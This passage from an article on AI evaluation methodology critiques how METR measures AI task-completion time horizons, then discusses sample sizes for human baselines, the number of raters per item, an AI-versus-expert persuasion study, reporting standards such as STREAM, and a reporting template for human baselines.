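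First, several people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. Then each model attempts the same tasks, typically eight times each, and software scores every attempt as a success or failure. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time:

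$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the task's human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The logarithm makes the step from 1 to 2 hours as large as the step from 8 to 16 hours. METR also gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

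In 2025 this method gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. According to Faisal, the doubling time in the November 2026 update is about 3.6 months.

### Who timed the tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original tasks with a suite of 228 called Time Horizon 1.1. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates that 29% of the tasks have a time estimated by an expert instead of a measured one. The table combines this figure with METR's published counts.

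| Human time | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | METR employees, three or four attempts per task |
| About a minute to 8 hours | 131 | mostly outside contractors, with about 40 tasks estimated |
| 8 to 30 hours | 31 | 5 timed, 26 estimated |

A larger share of task times is now estimated than in the original paper, where people timed 148 tasks and researchers estimated times for another 21, or about 12%. Most of the timed tasks had about four attempts.

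Even the five timed long tasks may not have real completion times. Five of the 228 tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. METR rates each as an eight-hour task and counts a model as successful if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours. The timed long tasks are probably the RE-Bench tasks, since the original suite had six timed long tasks and the paper describes six RE-Bench tasks rated this way. If so, the eight hours come from the organisers' time limit, and no long task's rating is based on how long someone took to finish it.

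The November update added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimated. METR had paid its earlier contractors for up to eight hours per task, which would not be enough to time a week of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

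### The attempts that METR left out

In the original study, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks and 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. METR used only the successful attempts to set the human times.

Suppose ten people try a task. Four finish, in two, three, four and six hours, and the other six are still stuck after six hours. The geometric mean of the four successful times is about 3.5 hours, but the median person needs more than six. Leaving out failures makes the task look shorter than it is. A model that solves it is credited with only a 3.5-hour task, which lowers the model's estimated horizon. In ARC-AGI-3, baselines that include only finishers also set a tougher standard for AI systems.

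Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. But they argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or missing expertise. Contractors could also earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving to another task, much like the testers in the ARC-AGI studies.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours.

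Other errors in the human times push the horizon up. In March, METR (2026) published an analysis of how its modelling choices affect the results. It found that 80% of individual completion times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task rated at eight hours could therefore take two hours or 32. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately those whose lengths someone overestimated. Correcting for it might reduce the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between seven and nine, although METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

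The two corrections are similar in size but opposite in direction, so they may partly cancel out. Confirming this would require timing more people on long tasks.

### How four tasks can decide the horizon

An invented example shows why the number of long tasks matters so much. A model attempts 96 tasks once each. It solves 38 of 40 tasks that take people 15 minutes, 34 of 40 that take an hour, and eight of 12 that take four hours. There are only four 16-hour tasks. The table shows how the fitted horizons change with the number of 16-hour tasks solved, with all other results unchanged and every task weighted equally.

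| 16-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 of 4 | 7 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 2 of 4 | 11.5 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 3 of 4 | 24 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 4 of 4 | 98 hours | 3.5 hours |

If the model solves two of the four tasks, its horizon is 11.5 hours. Solving three would double that, and solving only one would cut it by more than a third. If it solves all four, its horizon is 98 hours, even though the longest task takes 16 hours. The curve has to reach 50% somewhere, but without failures on long tasks, the data barely constrain where.

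Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the 34 tasks whose contents are public. METR traced the difference almost entirely to RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR concluded that the drop probably just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

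METR's confidence intervals reflect this sensitivity. METR calculates them by repeatedly redrawing the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at random, allowing repeats, and refitting the curve each time. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. In the invented example with two successes, if each redraw had four 16-hour tasks, one redraw in 16 would include only solved ones. That is frequent enough to push the top of the interval to around 98 hours.

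*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Understanding AI notes that METR's chart shows the interval only when readers hover over the model's dot, and that the 12-hour figure contributed to an impression of accelerating progress.

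The intervals account for random variation in which tasks are in the suite and how the model's attempts turned out. They don't cover errors in the human times, the choice of curve, or differences between the tasks and real work. Including random error in the human times widens them by a modest 14%, according to ErnestScribbler. But if METR's contractors were systematically slower or faster than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

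Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty in METR's estimates. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But changing the tasks also changes the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

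### Fifty percent or eighty

A 50% success rate is a low standard for a worker. METR also publishes the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which follows from the same curve:

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The models in the original study had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the gap was about tenfold. The claim that it "can do 12-hour tasks" uses the 50% threshold, and the same attempts give a horizon of about 70 minutes at the 80% threshold.

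A single curve with two parameters determines both horizons, so they are not independent measurements. METR tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, where it had occasionally failed. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because with no failures on easy tasks the best-fitting curve was steeper and reached 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

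The critique *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower a model's reliability more than the easy ones raise it. But METR fits its curve directly to the models' successes and failures. Variation in difficulty makes these more mixed at each length, which makes the curve shallower and already shortens the 80% horizon. METR's own checks suggest that the horizons are too short, since reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

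Many jobs need even higher reliability. One of the original paper's main authors writes in a discussion of the measure's limitations for METR (2026) that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR has in its whole suite. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

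### What "does eight-hour tasks" leaves out

The people who timed the tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

The people METR timed were new to each task. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code on a handful of real problems from it. The contractors took five to 18 times longer. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. If the same ratio applied elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take someone who knows the project between about half an hour and an hour and a half. METR therefore compares its human times to the work of a new hire or freelancer.

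METR's method would give these skilled contractors a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, again because the contractors had incentives to give up. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the contractors' success rates to define a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than they were. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing models' success rates with the contractors' is fairer in principle, but the result depends on how often contractors abandoned tasks they could have finished.

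A model with an eight-hour horizon may always succeed on some eight-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports this pattern for GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. Someone who wants to use a model for a particular job therefore needs to know which group the job falls into, which they can't learn from the horizon.

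The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check. The November update added tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

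### Critics of the level and critics of the trend

A single model's horizon is the easiest estimate to challenge. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. It adds that the topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

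METR largely accepts that individual estimates are imprecise. In its discussion of limitations, the writer says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He considers the long-run growth rate the important result, and it is less sensitive to these errors. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's analysis corresponds to only about four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

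An error that grows with task length would be more serious. The author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most long tasks have no measured times, so METR could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025 if it consistently over- or underestimated their length. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger contractors may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and could change the doubling time. This could not be tested with the public data.

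Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI systems rises with the time a task takes humans, and found almost no increase between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

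People often draw conclusions from the chart that go well beyond these measurements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes the suggestion that AI models may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR also rejects that inference in its FAQ, because most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to apply the chart to everyday research work, but it is weaker evidence against METR's measurements because Naam derived the horizons from scores on a different index of AI capabilities.

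### Borrowing other people's timings

METR defends the trend partly by pointing to similar trends elsewhere. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) calculated horizons from other benchmarks. The horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

Many benchmarks publish only a model's overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve. In those cases, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, which means the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people an hour and a model solves 80% of them. With the assumed slope, the model's 50% horizon is about five hours, although no task in the benchmark takes that long. If the true slope is twice as steep, the horizon is 2.2 hours.

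The human times in these benchmarks may also be less reliable. *Against the METR graph*, in a reply to readers at Transformer, argues that many of the times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, so the benchmarks' agreement with METR's trend is weaker evidence than it seems.

For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Using those estimates, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They attribute at least part of the difference to annotators underestimating how long contractors need for the easiest problems. Such underestimates would make the older, weaker models look worse than they were and progress since then look faster.

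## How many people and items a comparison needs, and what to report

METR has few human timings for long tasks because each one takes a skilled person a full day or more. Most human baselines take far less time, so researchers can choose how many people to test and how many items to give each person. The balance between people and items can matter more than the total number of answers collected.

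### Three ways to spend 3,000 answers

Suppose a team can collect 3,000 answers about whether images are real or AI-generated. It could show the same three images to 1,000 people, the same 30 to 100 people, or the same 100 to 30 people. The variance formula from generalizability theory predicts the standard error of the average score under each plan. The table uses the earlier example's assumptions: an average of 75%, a standard deviation of 10 points in people's skill and 20 points in the images' difficulty, and a residual variance of 0.1375. In the last column, the team prepares 600 images and spreads the answers evenly over them, so different people see different images.

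| Plan | Standard error, same images for everyone | Standard error, images from a pool of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 3 images each | 11.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 people, 30 images each | 3.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 30 people, 100 images each | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |

When everyone sees the same images and each answer costs the same, the best ratio of images (*K*) to people (*N*) is

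$$\frac{K}{N} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}$$

Here that is 0.04/0.01, or four images per person tested. The ideal plan has about 27 people and 110 images, but it is hardly better than 30 people and 100 images. If the images' difficulty varied by only five points, 100 people with 30 images each would do best, with a standard error of 1.6 points. A team that doesn't know the variances can estimate them in a pilot study or choose the middle plan, which is never the worst of the three in these examples.

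The order reverses with a pool of 600 images. All three plans then cover the same 600 images, so differences in difficulty add little error and the number of people matters most. Kamali and colleagues' website worked this way with 599 images. However, someone has to prepare 600 good images instead of three, and the AI system should judge all of them too.

### Averages and individuals

Showing three images each to 1,000 people is the best plan in the last column for estimating an average. But it is useless for identifying who can tell real images from fake ones, because even a perfect score on three two-choice items is not significantly better than chance.

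With 30 images, the cutoff is 20 right answers. About 89% of people who are 75% accurate pass, but only 29% of those who are 60% accurate do. With 100 images, the cutoff is 59. Nearly everyone who is 75% accurate passes, as do 62% of those who are 60% accurate. A test needs about 160 images to give a 60%-accurate person an 80% chance of passing.

If the goal is to test individuals, everyone should see the same images, or sets of equal difficulty, so that nobody passes because they got easier images. This differs from estimating the average, where using the same few images for everyone was the worst choice.

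A study of how many people have an ability needs many people and many items. If 15 of 30 people pass a 100-image test, the 95% interval for the share who would pass runs from 31% to 69%. The middle plan is a good compromise and, by a rough calculation, gives the most precise estimate of how much people's skill varies, so researchers can describe individuals without a cutoff.

### When several people judge each item

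Much of the research on dividing a budget between people and items concerns the related problem of how many people should judge each item. Developers often ask raters whether a comment is offensive or a chatbot's answer is safe, then score models by how closely their answers match the raters'.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulator to real sets of ratings and used it to create two artificial models. One model's responses had the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's deviated from it by a known amount, so a sensitive test should find the first model better. For many common measures, five to ten responses per item were not enough. When the measure was a model's average distance from the human ratings, even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item.

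The best way to divide a fixed budget between raters and items depended on the measure. In the simulation, adding raters helped more when the measure was average distance, and adding items helped more when it was the number of items on which one model came closer than the other. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports a similar split in a follow-up study. Comparing models with the raters' majority vote favours more items, while capturing the range of opinion favours more raters, often over ten per item. With the right division, about 1,000 ratings could be enough.

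*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) seems to support the opposite conclusion. On a fixed budget, rating each document once produced more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

These findings are compatible because extra raters help most when people's opinions determine the answer key. Whether an image is AI-generated doesn't depend on opinion, so 25 more viewers won't make the answer key more accurate. The advice to use 25 raters therefore doesn't transfer directly to a human baseline with right and wrong answers. For estimating the average score on such a test, using a wider range of items usually helps more than adding people.

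Homan and colleagues also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, one rater judges many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used data that identified the raters, including social media comments that the same people had rated in batches of 20. When the simulation kept the batches together, the smallest budget that produced a significant difference rose from 500 ratings to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for average distance. These increases are approximate because the researchers tested only a few budgets, and none between 1,000 and 2,500.

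For two-choice questions, a formula from Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, provides a quick check. If people's true rate differs from 50% by δ, a two-sided test needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

independent answers for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. That is 42 answers if people are 75% accurate but about 1,640 if they are 54% accurate, like the listeners who judged cloned voices. Real studies need more, because their answers are not independent.

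Lee wrote the formula for studies in which people choose between two models' responses, and advises researchers to estimate δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. If they can't collect as many judgments as the formula requires, they should report that the study was too small, not that the models are equal. The advice on reporting is sound, but a pilot gives a poor estimate of δ. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 judgments, which implies a study of about 730 judgments. The 95% interval around that 56% runs from 41% to 70%, and at 70% the study would need only 66. Planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice avoids this problem.

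### A plan based on an earlier effect

Using an effect from another study as a guide is also risky, as Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They tested whether people and AI together answer questions more accurately than AI alone by sending each question either to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini or to people, depending on how confident each was. The questions came from nine sources and covered specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and detecting deception.

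To plan the study, they took effect sizes from earlier research on fact-checking, in which AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, people 80.6%, and the combination 89.3%. They simulated 2,000 studies of each size, from 250 to 2,000 items in steps of 250. For 90% power, they needed 250 items to detect the difference between people and AI, and 1,500 to detect the difference between the combination and AI alone. Since 250 was the smallest size they tried, fewer might have been enough for the first comparison.

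The combination needed so many more items because its expected advantage was only 1.6 points, compared with a seven-point gap between people and AI. The required number of items is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference.

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 items, but their final comparison used only 952. They left out 300 that the AI almost always answered correctly, and used 40% of the rest to set the rules for choosing between people and AI. To keep 1,500 for the comparison, they would have needed 2,500 items left after the first exclusion.

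The combination was right 69.3% of the time and AI alone 68.9%, a difference of four items. Xu and colleagues put the power to detect such a small gain at 5.4%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms when there is no difference. If only one of the two methods was right on 2% of items, detecting a gain of this size would take about 12,000 items. On the same assumption, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −0.5 to 1.3 points. The study would then be too small to show that the combination helps, but it would still make the 1.6-point gain they had planned for look unlikely on these questions.

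The gap between people and AI was much clearer, at 19 points. But the human score of 49.9% came from majority votes among three people per item. Individual responses were right 43.5% of the time, so combining three votes raised the human baseline by more than six points.

The unit of analysis also affected the result of a smaller comparison, on 122 items where the AI was least confident. The human-AI combination was significantly better than AI alone in an analysis of individual responses, but not in an analysis of majority votes. The analysis of individual responses had 366 observations, three per item, although the AI gave only one final answer per item. The raw difference was less than two percentage points.

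### Did the AI beat every expert or the average one?

A study of experts needs enough of them to represent their profession, and enough data on each to support claims about individuals. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four preregistered experiments. In three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy questions by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated their attitude before and after. In the fourth, the persuader asked them to donate to charity.

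The 295 human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, as well as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. Of the debaters, 43 seem to have returned for a second experiment after coaching. Nineteen canvassers took part in one experiment and 18 in another. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders and recruited as many people as their time and budget allowed. They did not use a power calculation to set the number of persuaders.

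The AI systems moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. That was 6.0 points more than elite debaters and 4.1 points more than debaters after coaching. The advantage over canvassers was 5.9 points (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). Hackenburg and colleagues did not correct for testing several groups, but the canvasser result had p < 0.001, so it would have remained significant after a correction for a handful of comparisons.

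These are comparisons with the average persuader in each group. The statistical model included a term for each persuader, so the intervals account for the possibility that other debaters or canvassers might have done better or worse. But it treated the ten policy questions as fixed, so the results are less certain for other topics.

The researchers also reported that no individual human exceeded the AI. This is harder to establish because each of the 56 debaters had only about 18 conversations before coaching. If similar people's attitudes after a conversation have a standard deviation of about 20 points, as the published intervals roughly imply, a debater's average has a standard error of nearly five points. A debater as persuasive as the AI could easily appear no better than the other debaters.

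Hackenburg and colleagues calculated 318 estimates, counting coached debaters separately, and none was above the AI's. Their method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average to correct for luck, which also makes outstanding scores rarer. Without that adjustment or any correction for multiple comparisons, three persuaders were significantly better than the AI. If all 318 had matched the AI, about 16 would have reached that level by luck.

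The small differences between persuaders are better evidence. For elite debaters, the estimated standard deviation in persuasiveness was zero, so the researchers cautiously used 0.7 points instead, the figure for all groups together. With so little variation, a six-point lead would put the AI ahead of practically every debater. If the true standard deviation were 2.5 points, which a study of this size could miss, about one debater in 120 would match the AI. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the average expert, and probably about nearly all experts of these kinds, but not about every expert.

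*This House Debates AI* (2026) compared a language model with individual human debaters instead. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 on average score, with five raters judging each debate. The raters scored debating quality, so this result doesn't contradict the persuasion experiments. Describing the model only as "competitive with experts" would leave out that five debaters scored higher.

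### What reporting standards require

Two recent standards could help readers of model reports tell such claims apart. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a minimum level and a full-credit level. The minimum for a human baseline includes a summary of the scores and the resources people could use. Full credit also requires the report to state how the evaluators recruited and motivated people, how long a typical question took, how uncertain the scores are, and why the evaluators chose a particular summary statistic. All of this has to appear in the model report itself, even if another organisation ran the test. The standard calls a power calculation the ideal way to choose the sample size, but does not require one.

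Evaluators can choose which statistic to report, though STREAM recommends using the same measures for people and models wherever possible. Applied strictly, this recommendation would prevent a company from comparing a pooled human score with the score of a single model. But the criteria for human baselines do not mention pooled scores or per-person cutoffs, so a company could report the share of experts who passed a test without explaining how it chose the pass mark.

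STREAM's requirements on items are also incomplete. A report must give the number of items in the test and, for full credit, disclose important differences, such as people answering only some of the items. It doesn't have to state how many items each person answered, or whether the uncertainty covers items as well as people. In STREAM's example, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If the questions were treated as fixed, a standard deviation of about 19 points in the experts' scores would produce that interval, but the example doesn't explain how to interpret it.

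These gaps are understandable in a standard for chemical and biological tests, where evaluators usually give experts a long exam and report the average. They would matter more if developers used the same checklist for consumer surveys, because a survey that has only three items and requires people to answer all of them correctly to pass could satisfy most of the checklist.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers AI evaluations of every kind. Its framework, derived from a review of 52 papers, follows an evaluation from design to publication. It puts preregistration in the design stage, and pilots and baselines in the stage before the evaluation runs. Its main list has no separate entry for statistical power or multiple comparisons.

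The framework deliberately lets evaluators fill in only part of a card. Ghosh and colleagues argue that earlier forms and checklists were not widely adopted because they required too much manual work. Their software collects information that organisations have already published and leaves preregistration systems to record decisions made before a test. This makes cards easier to produce, but the software will not collect information such as the date when researchers fixed a cutoff.

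Their audit of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks shows that current reporting falls far short of both standards. Reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The typical benchmark had about a tenth of the documentation the software looks for. Where developers and outside evaluators reported on the same thing, the outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the fields for basic settings and the developers filled in none.

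The audit did not examine human baselines, so it can't show how many model reports follow STREAM. But companies that omit a model's basic settings seem unlikely to report how many people would have passed a human test by guessing.

### When each answer costs $25

Researchers can reasonably object that good human baselines cost too much, especially when few people have the necessary expertise. The fifteen experts in STREAM's example, working for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, would cost up to $24,000 before bonuses. At the example's average of 7.5 minutes per question, each expert could answer 64 questions in eight hours, at a cost of $25 per answer.

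Suppose a company has $7,500, enough for 300 such answers. The table assumes that experts average 62%, with standard deviations of 15 points in skill and 20 points in question difficulty.

| Plan | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 5 experts, the same 60 questions each | 7.6 points |
| 15 experts, the same 20 questions each | 6.4 points |
| 15 experts, 20 questions each, spread evenly over 60 | 5.2 points |

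Splitting a longer test among the experts lowers the error without taking more of their time. Even so, the 95% interval would extend about ten points in each direction. That is precise enough to show that an AI system scoring 90% is ahead of the average expert, but not to show that a system scoring 68% is.

Fifteen experts may not exist or may not be available. A company that finds only three can still publish each one's score and describe them as three people, without claiming to have measured experts in general. A standard that rejected such small studies could encourage companies to drop human baselines altogether. STREAM allows a report to omit the baseline if it explains why and offers another reference point, such as a score that a panel of specialists considers worrying. Three experts' scores would often add useful evidence to the panel's opinion.

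Cost is a much weaker reason for leaving out details of a finished study. Reporting the number of items per person, the full set of scores and the cutoff adds almost nothing to the study's cost. The risk of revealing dangerous information is a legitimate reason to keep the questions secret, but it doesn't apply to these details.

Calculating suitable intervals takes more skill, particularly for small tests. Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, on tests with fewer than 100 items. In simulations, they were often inaccurate. He recommends reporting an interval for the difference between two systems tested on the same items. His free software chooses a method automatically.

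### A reporting template

The template below would fit in a press release or model report. The right-hand column shows it filled in for an invented study of whether people can tell real food photographs from AI-generated ones, and whether a detection program does better.

| What to report | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Who took part | 200 UK adults from an online panel, with quotas for age and sex; nine others failed an attention check |
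| Items | 40 images per person, half real and half AI-generated, spread evenly over a pool of 400 |
| Chance level | 50%, or 20 out of 40 |
| All scores, out of 40 | 0–15: 2 people; 16–20: 19; 21–25: 64; 26–30: 78; 31–35: 33; 36–40: 4 |
| Per-person cutoff, and when the team fixed it | 26 out of 40, in a preregistration before the study began |
| People who passed | 115, compared with 8 expected if everyone guessed |
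| Number of significance tests | 200 per-person tests, used only to count passes; one planned comparison with the program; three comparisons between age groups, with Holm's correction |
| Average score | 66% (95% interval 64% to 68%, allowing for variation in both people and images) |
| AI system's score | 74% on all 400 images, a lead of 8 points (95% interval 3 to 13) |
| Headline | "People correctly sort 66% of real and AI food photos, and a detection program sorts 74%" |

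The headline uses averages because the study planned to compare them. The 57.5% pass rate would make a worse headline because it leaves out many people who have some ability. After removing the variation in scores due to chance, the standard deviation of people's true accuracy is about nine percentage points. If true accuracy follows a bell curve, about 96% of participants would beat a coin toss in the long run, and about 16% would be right more than three quarters of the time.

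The template leaves out a pooled score because it would be meaningless here. Twenty people judged each image, so even if they had all been guessing, at least one would almost certainly have been right.

If each answer takes ten seconds, the 8,000 answers in this study take about 22 hours of people's time. At £12 an hour, about what Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people their persuaders talked to, that costs roughly £270 before the panel's fees. Deezer's survey collected 27,000 answers but covered only three songs.
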